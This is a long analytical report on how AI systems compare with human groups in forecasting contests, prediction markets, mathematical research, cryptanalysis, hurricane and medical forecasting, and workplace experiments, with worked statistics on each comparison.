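Suppose people without AI solve 50 out of 100 problems, an AI solves 70, and people using that AI solve 80. A new model then solves 85 without help, more than any earlier human group, including those that used AI. But people soon start using the new model too, and together they solve 90. This raises the human baseline from 80 to 90, which is above what the model solves alone.

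DeepMind fixes the group's technology at a past date, which keeps the baseline constant. But an employer deciding whether to keep any staff needs to know whether people still improve on what the AI would do alone.

People working with computers may not always outperform computers alone. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually adds very little.

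People who review an AI's answers can make the result worse. If an AI gets 95 answers out of 100 right, and a reviewer corrects three of its five mistakes but overrules six correct answers, the final score is 92. To improve the result, people need knowledge the AI lacks, and they must also recognize when to overrule it, which becomes harder as its mistakes become rarer and less obvious.

### Trust, authority and questions of value

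Societies contribute trust as well as reasoning. A village nurse may persuade patients to accept a vaccine that they would refuse from a stranger with better arguments. They may also tell her about symptoms they would hide from anyone else, so trust affects what a decision-maker can find out. People might come to trust an AI the same way if it had a long record of good advice, but intelligence alone would not give it that record.

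Authority doesn't follow from intelligence either. A court can settle a dispute because people accept its right to decide, even if a law professor in the audience reasons better than the judge. Evans and colleagues note that a courtroom works through defined roles such as judge, attorney and jury, whoever fills them. An AI could in principle fill one of these roles, but only if people let it. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger object that AI has no accountability, which is a good reason for caution. A judge who takes bribes can go to prison, but it isn't clear what the equivalent punishment would be for a model.

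People could also give up authority gradually without deciding to. An official who can never find a fault in an AI's recommendations may end up signing all of them. Evans and colleagues propose that governments use their own AI systems to check other AI systems. For example, a labour department's AI might examine whether a company's hiring software disadvantages some groups. The department would keep the legal power to act but would depend on its AI to know when to use that power.

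Questions of value are different again, because people don't agree on what would count as a smarter answer. Suppose a town can afford either a clinic, which would mostly help its older residents now, or flood defences, which would mostly protect people who are not yet born. An AI might forecast the cost and effects of each better than the council and all its advisers, but there is no agreed test for how much weight future residents deserve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to single scores doesn't apply to a system that is best at every task, but people would still dispute which answer about the town's duty to future residents is best.

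An AI could still improve the debate. It might show that a councillor's position is inconsistent or rests on a false belief about floods. If moral questions have correct answers, a very capable AI might be better than people at finding them, although people would have trouble checking its answers. The town may want to vote anyway, even if an AI could predict the result perfectly, because voting gives the people who will live with the decision a share in making it.

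## AI against groups of human forecasters

Forecasting is the most direct test of how AI compares with collective judgement. Crowds, expert teams and AIs can all forecast the same event, such as an election, and people can then check the forecasts against the result. This is harder for questions such as what a town owes its future residents, on which people may never agree.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought this applied particularly to teams, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible because chance plays a large part in the events, and that trained people are already close to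 the limit of accuracy.

The word "meaningfully" allows AI to equal the best teams, or even to beat them slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

It also matters whether the AI has to beat the best individual, the combined forecast of a crowd or team, or the price in a market where people bet money.

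### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, holds regular contests between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters with excellent records. A typical bot is a language model with added software that searches the news, makes several forecasts and combines them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed between January and April 2026 on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them.

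Metaculus picks the bot team using only questions that the professionals don't answer. It takes the ten bots with the highest total scores on those questions, so a bot can't get into the team by being lucky on the questions used to compare the teams. For both teams, the forecast is the median of the members' probabilities on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on questions about a quantity.

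If the bot team gave a probability of $b$ to what actually happened and the professionals gave it $h$, the bots' head-to-head score is

$$100 \ln \frac{b}{h}$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Suppose the bots think an event is 70% likely and the professionals think it is 60% likely. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.6) = 15.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.4) = −28.8.

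The table shows the bots' average score in each season that had a professional team. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
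| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6, as implied by the p-value |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. For example, if the professionals gave it 60%, the bots would have given it 49%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%.

In spring the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, so they could use slightly later news, but they could not see what the professionals thought. The professionals may also have had help from AI, since *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, says that human forecasters, including the professionals, use language models. The contest is therefore partly between AI and people who use AI. That makes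 it a suitable test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which allows the humans some tools, but weaker evidence of how unaided people would do.

In spring, small teams of bots did better than either the best bot alone or larger teams. The best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until performance levelled off at about 50 members. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Bots added later are less accurate, and the ten best make up under 4% of a team of 274, so they have little influence on the median. Many bots also use the same few language models, so they probably share errors, as copies of one model do.

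### What a statistical tie shows

Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear by chance 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equal. The data are also compatible with the bots typically giving the actual outcome about 7% less probability than the professionals (a true score of −7) or about 6% more (a true score of 6).

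The uncertainty is large because a few surprising results can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose the bots give an event a 1% chance, the professionals give it 5%, and it happens. The bots score −161 on that question, which lowers their average over 99 questions by 1.6 points, more than their deficit in spring. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

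Both 2026 results are too close to show which team is better, but the gap has shrunk a great deal since the second quarter of 2025. The spring interval lies entirely above the one for that quarter, so the change between them is unlikely to be luck. The further change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

People still do well in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Rankings of so many entrants depend partly on luck, so Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous. But a bot team can roughly equal the professional team without the best bot equaling the best professional.

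### The Metaculus Cup and the community forecast

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AIs, compares individual entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. In the previous Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the top two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Jeffrey Liang built the September winner in under 150 hours and beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

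An AI that wins the Cup has outscored every human who entered, but the field is weaker than its size suggests. Entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and most answer few of the questions. About 1,130 people entered the spring 2026 Cup, but only 54 forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. A season has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. The scoring also rewards staying close to the truth for longer, which favours a program that can check the news all day over people who have other work to do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results.

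The Cup placings don't show whether the winner beat the crowd. Metaculus combines everyone's forecasts on a question into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. That median has ranked in the top ten on the site over every two-year period since 2016, so very few people beat it for long. An entrant could win one Cup and still be less accurate than the community in the long run.

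Metaculus did not enter its community as a team against the professionals and bots, so the best evidence comes from its separate leaderboard of language models that all use the same simple prompt. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that such models would pass the community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. In May, *AI forecasting in 2026* put them close to the community but still behind the professionals.

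Specialised bots do better than these simple ones. The blogger Scott Alexander places all the rivals on one rough scale in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*:

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0 |
| Best language model without special software | 20 |
| Combined crowd | 25 |
| Best specialised AI | 30 |
| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Prediction markets | 25–50 |
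| Best human team in ideal conditions | 40–50 |

Some of these numbers are guesses, and the summer team result suggests that the gap between AI and professionals has narrowed. The best AIs have probably passed the public crowd, but a direct contest would be much stronger evidence of that than the scale is.

### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts have been exceptionally accurate over many questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with them. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14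 and 0.16).

Half of the questions are about numbers in public databases, such as share prices. AI had matched the superforecasters on these by May, and has an obvious advantage at looking up large amounts of data. The other half come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on this half too. However, the institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

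The human forecast in the comparison is the median of 39 superforecasters, who each forecast once in July 2024 and did not work as a team. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. It cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

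The people and the AIs also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It measures error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On questions from prediction platforms, the institute then subtracts the market's error. If a forecaster says 70%, the market says 60% and the event happens, the forecaster's error is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16. The adjusted score is −0.07, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

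The published scores can mislead because the institute converts the adjusted scores to an index that depends on the current pool of questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their score fell because the questions in the pool had become harder.

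### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each question taken from a prediction platform, so a system could do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much entrants add to the price. Of 527 forecasters with enough results, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because, among 527 forecasters, some would appear to beat the market by luck.

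This comparison is harsher than it sounds because the scoring uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, ten days more recent than the price entrants see. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, about three-quarters, did no better than a system that simply copied it.

The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because systems in this part of the test have tools, and it had already disclosed that seeing a price helps. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. A forecast close to the market price wasn't necessarily copied from it, because half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and a good forecaster working alone would often give nearly the same answer.

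Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market. Each result is statistically significant in a test that does not account for the other entrants (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers such a test fair because others had singled out both before the analysis. This reasoning is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for doing well on the same leaderboard. The superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions. Both may have a real advantage over the market, but this is far from certain.

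Whether a model needs a market price matters most when people want a forecast on a subject no market covers. ForecastBench ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 on the index with it and 51.5 without it, while a forecaster who always says 50% would score 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, which is higher than the models scored even when they had it. These models lacked the news searches that competitive bots use, so the best systems would presumably do much better than these did without a price.

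The Financial Times compared how well an AI, the market and superforecasters predicted US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices, while the superforecasters consistently beat the market. In September 2025 the superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut when the market put the probability in the low 90s. They were right, but one success is weak evidence of better judgement, since the market also expected the cut.

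### Betting against the market

An AI that could beat market prices should be able to make money from them, and some people have used AI to do so. A co-founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Hindustan Times also reports that the start-up FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 in about three months by betting where its AI disagreed with the market.

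Such stories are weak evidence because people hear about the winners. Someone who bets everything at even odds and wins 16 times in a row turns $35 into about $2.3 million. The chance of this is 1 in 65,536, so if a million people tried it, about 15 would succeed by luck. A long series of small winning bets would be much more convincing, especially if the trader had announced the experiment in advance. FutureSearch's 6% is less extreme, but it covers only three months.

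AI looks worse in contests that publish every result. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes a contest in which eight leading models traded US technology shares over four rounds. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. In each of 11 such contests, at least one model made a profit, but the median model did so in only two. Reporting only the best model from each contest would therefore have made AI look profitable every time. However, trading shares for two weeks is a different skill from forecasting elections, and most human fund managers also fail to beat the market.

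AI may also make markets harder to beat. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, AI is already flooding Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. As AI traders correct prices, the market combines human and machine judgement, so an AI that only equals it may still be more accurate than any purely human market was.

### How much better a forecaster could be

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, because AI has not clearly beaten a professional team. But most of these contests cover much more than geopolitics, so they test the prediction only loosely. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, that people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, is less certain. If it is right, AI should stop improving soon after it catches up. The small change from spring to summer 2026 fits this, but it would take many more seasons to tell whether AI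 has stopped improving or only paused.

The researcher Daniel Reeves also thinks the limit may be close. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep matches uncertain. Skilled forecasters improve on the Brier score of someone who always says 50% by about 0.04 in the sports data but 0.13 on Metaculus, so world events have been much more predictable than football.

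Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people, but he expects the gains in practice to be modest. He estimates that if a market gave an event a 50% chance and it then happened, the best possible AI would have given it 54% to 62%. An insurer with thousands of policies would value that improvement greatly, but someone making a single decision might never notice it.

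### Long-range questions

The Metaculus Cup covers questions only about four months ahead, but a council planning flood defences needs forecasts for decades ahead. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check what they predict about the 2030s. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, although he has no rigorous test to support this.

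Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But 300 days is short compared with the life of a flood barrier, and an AI's accuracy may decline differently as it forecasts further ahead.

Researchers could avoid the wait by asking an AI about past events as though they had not yet happened. But the model may have learned the answer in training or find it in a search, and telling it to pretend it doesn't know works badly. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system that appeared to beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. Before a final statistical correction, which the researchers did not apply to the crowd, the system scored 0.0999. The result was not repeated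 on other questions.

A cleaner method would be to train a model only on text written before a certain date. For a twenty-year forecast, the text would have to end around 2006. Much less digital text exists from before then, so the model would probably be weaker for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

Other researchers are recording forecasts now so they can score them later. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents side-by-side predictions from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies. Readers can sort the questions by time horizon.

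Planners also want to know what their choices would change, such as how much damage a barrier would prevent. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, the experts he spoke to still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

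Both people and AIs have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little, but these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. This works badly when the past is a poor guide, which is more likely over twenty years than over four months. Because people and AIs made the same mistake, averaging their forecasts would not have corrected it.

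## AI against research communities, expert panels and workplace teams

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations that describe flowing fluids, in 88 hours in September 2026. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so one machine seems to have beaten a whole research field, though not under common rules like those of a forecasting contest. The mathematicians had far more time, but the model started with everything they had published. Judging such a result requires knowing which group the AI beat, who guided it and whose work it used.

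### Famous open problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for one year was four. In this wave, some solutions came from AI and others from people with heavy AI assistance. One might suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, but djbinder found no support for this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those that people had produced over the past decade.

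The comparison favours AI because it covers only problems that mathematicians had not solved when the wave began, and leaves out the thousands of theorems they had already proved. The 32 results show that AI can extend an existing field, but not that it could have built the field.

AI's failures are harder to count than its successes. OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 math problems and in October 2026 published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. About 42% of the results came with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the other proofs and repaired 14, which is normal in research at this level.

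A 6% success rate is still remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve, especially since Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The researchers in a field could not try 4,000 hard problems in a few weeks. But OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed on, so outsiders can't tell whether it fails in particular subjects.

The model had little human guidance but used a great deal of human work. According to the blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, most results came from a single prompt, which told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised his favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He was stunned that the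 model had used the trick, and two papers built on it, to solve two problems that he thought could hardly be less related.

AI has done less well on a fixed test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Bloom had picked the 68 for interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026, so the test excluded problems that AI had already solved. A budget of $300 would pay a professional mathematician for only a few hours, and one would normally expect no solutions in that time.

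A problem can also be listed as open because few people have looked for a solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's website of Erdős problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, but nobody had connected the solutions with the list. When AI solves an obscure problem, it may have outperformed only the two or three people who once spent a week on it rather than a research community.

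### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the problem became one of the most studied in its field. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ such pairs. A large square grid gives about $2n$, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair is shared by two points.

One can do better by shrinking the grid. If the points have whole-number coordinates, a distance of $\sqrt{65}$ connects each point to 16 others, because $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$ and each of these sums works in eight directions. Shrinking the grid until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes 1 therefore gives about $8n$ pairs. Larger numbers can be sums of two squares in more ways, and by choosing them well Erdős reached

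$$n^{\,1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most mathematicians believed him. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was much higher, at a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's arrangements have at least

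$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. This guarantee overtakes $8n$ only when there are more than about $10^{64}$ points, so nobody will ever draw a picture of the improvement. But it does eventually overtake every grid of Erdős's kind.

Those grids depend on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers and $i$ is the square root of −1. In the Gaussian integers, 65 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying $2+i$ by $3+2i$ gives $4+7i$, and multiplying it by $3-2i$ gives $8-i$. These products correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares, $4^2+7^2$ and $8^2+1^2$. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. It proved that suitable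 systems exist by using tools that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew well.

OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. It had not prepared the model for this problem, and nobody guided the model towards the solution. People supplied the problem and the number theory, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

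The AI beat a research community that was about as strong as any. Noga Alon, a leading researcher in the area, thinks everyone in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem. They probably failed partly because most people who knew the problem didn't know the tools needed to solve it. Hiring committees may have a similar difficulty when each member holds different relevant information. Most of the researchers also believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample. A model that has learned from the literature on both the problem and the tools has an advantage here, but the advantage would be smaller on a problem whose specialists already know every relevant method.

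A week after the proof, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

### Results with a human guide

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. In the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he set the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler case and apply them in the right setting. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof also traces back to an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a related problem.

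One expert working with an AI did what number theorists had failed to do for more than 150 years. This is very strong evidence of what such a pair can do, but weaker evidence about AI alone, because the expert's choice of direction may have been the step that others missed. The October results suggest that guidance is becoming less necessary, though the best of them, a partial result on the same hypothesis, was one of the few that took more than one prompt.

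Credit can be hard to divide even when no human works alongside the model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic suggested that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution may have drawn on his unpublished work, but the company denies this.

Besides answering questions, a research community decides which ones are worth asking, explains the answers and trains people who can use them. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. People still do much of the judging where no computer check exists. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes 30 mathematicians gathering at Harvard to grade AI answers to just ten problems. At least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade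 on seven of them.

### Checking thousands of pages

Turning long proofs into code that a computer can check is a better test of whether many AI agents can work together. The largest such job so far was the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries. Scientific American puts the human proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days, or about 625 pages a day at the higher page count. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

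In a later job of this kind, Axiom's agents converted a 7,654-page reference work called the Stacks Project. An in-house expert first taught the agents what good work looked like. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that staff imposed a loose hierarchy rather than planning every step, and the agents found tasks that they could do in parallel. Anthropic's agents had even less supervision when they converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job that Anthropic had expected to take years. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, people gave only occasional high-level advice, and the agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them.

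In these cases the AI beat only an estimate of how long people would have needed to do the same conversion. It did not beat the mathematicians who wrote the proofs, because finding a proof is a different and usually harder task than checking one. Still, the agents coordinated far better than those on MoltBook, and each theorem had to fit with the ones before it. They had an unusual advantage, since the proof-checking program rejected any faulty step before another agent could build on it. A company designing a new product has nothing comparable to catch its employees' mistakes.

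### A signature scheme that experts had reviewed

Cryptographers test a new code by inviting each other to break it, so an AI and a research community can attempt the same task. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the attacker's work from about $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$. Anthropic says in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

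The researcher's guidance seems to have been about ambition at least as much as method. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work with instructions to look for "genuinely hard findings" rather than easy ones. The model also had the designers' full description of the scheme and decades of published work on breaking codes.

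The attack on HAWK is one of the clearest cases of an AI outperforming a research community, since the reviewers were looking for just such an attack and didn't find it. But nobody knows how many hours they spent on HAWK, and experts who review candidate standards usually have other jobs and several schemes to examine. It is also unclear how often the model has failed to break other schemes. Willison raises the same problem about ten proofs that OpenAI published in the summer of 2026, each found for under $2,000. The company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

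### Hurricane forecasts

A narrow system can also outperform an organisation. The US National Hurricane Center employs specialists who study many computer models and issue an official forecast for each storm. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared these forecasts with those of a Google DeepMind model through September 6 of the 2026 season. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

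The Center's forecasters can see the DeepMind model's predictions and rank it among their best tools. They could have matched its accuracy on storm paths by copying it. But they had to decide how far to trust it before each storm arrived, when the other models often disagreed. A forecast that moves only partway towards the best model will usually be less accurate than that model. The result therefore reflects how the Center weighs its sources more than what its staff know.

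The model outperformed the Center at one very important part of its job, but it can't fly an aircraft into a storm or persuade a mayor to evacuate a town. It also depends on organisations like the Center. It was trained on records of past weather and storms that meteorologists had compiled, and it needs fresh observations every day.

### The best of 24 experts is not a team of 24

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested skill at choosing experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The person or model taking the test designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each problem. Opus 5.5 got equally far with less than half the computing power, making it 2.3 times as efficient.

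The best human attempt on each problem is a harder standard to beat than any single expert, because the best attempts on eight problems may come from eight different people. But a team can do better still by combining what its members find. Suppose a training run has gone wrong for ten separate reasons, and each of 24 experts, working alone, has a 30% chance of finding each reason, independently of the others. The best expert will find about six. If all 24 pool their findings, they will have all ten more than 99% of the time.

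A real team might also do worse than its best member. It could follow the first confident speaker, or use up its computing power on experiments that different members wanted to run. *TasteVal* can't show which of these would happen, because the experts never worked together.

Even a large team advantage might not last. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A team four times as efficient as the best individual attempts would beat Opus 5.5, but at that pace a later model would catch up in under three months.

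### Doctors, alone and combined

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI reports a study comparing its system MAI-DxO with general physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. The study doesn't test whether AI outperforms groups, because each physician worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally bring in specialists for a case that puzzled a generalist.

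*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's earlier paper on MAI-DxO, describes the system as software that makes a language model play a group of doctors with different roles. If anything, the AI was closer to a panel than its human opponents were. A fairer opponent would be several human doctors with different specialities, who could question each other before ordering a test.

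In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, published in the journal PNAS, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared groups of doctors, groups of language models, and mixed groups. They took 2,133 written cases for which doctors had already submitted 40,762 sets of possible diagnoses, had five language models diagnose the same cases, and combined the answers within each group. The five models together did better than about 85% of individual doctors, but mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors and models tended to make different mistakes, so when the models all missed the correct diagnosis, a doctor had often listed it.

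The doctors never discussed a case, so they were a crowd rather than a panel. The models, which included GPT-4, are also several generations old. A newer model that made fewer mistakes would leave less for doctors to correct, and how much a mixed group would now gain over the best AI alone is unknown. The study does show that an AI can beat most individual members of a group and still be less accurate than a group that includes them.

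### A partner at work

The best-known workplace experiment compares two people with one person who has an AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. Participants spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own parts of the business, and expert judges scored the proposals. The table shows the average improvement over one person without AI, in standard deviations.

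| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations lifts an average proposal above about 64% of those from people working alone without AI. The AI also seemed to supply some of what a colleague from another department would have added. Commercial staff without AI mostly proposed commercial ideas, and technical staff mostly proposed technical ones, but their proposals were much more balanced when they used it.

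Giving someone who already had AI a human partner raised the average by only 0.02. However, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top 10%, which may matter more to a company that will develop only a few.

An employee wrote every prompt and chose what to submit, so the AI never competed with a team by itself. The human teams were pairs who worked together for a day, which left them little time to learn each other's strengths. A product at such a company also normally goes through laboratories, factories and consumer tests before anyone knows whether the idea was good. The assistant was weaker than current models, so the experiment probably understates what AI can now contribute to this kind of task.

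### Sustained work by a large organisation

Nobody seems to have tested AI working alone against a large, well-run organisation on a long project, with the same goal, budget and tools for both. The expert-collective threshold describes roughly this contest, but with a hypothetical group. In a real version, an engineering firm of 300 people and a set of AI agents might each design a water-treatment plant, deal with the suppliers and keep the plant running for three years. Most of the difficulty would come from tasks that no benchmark includes, such as noticing in the second year that the original plan was wrong.

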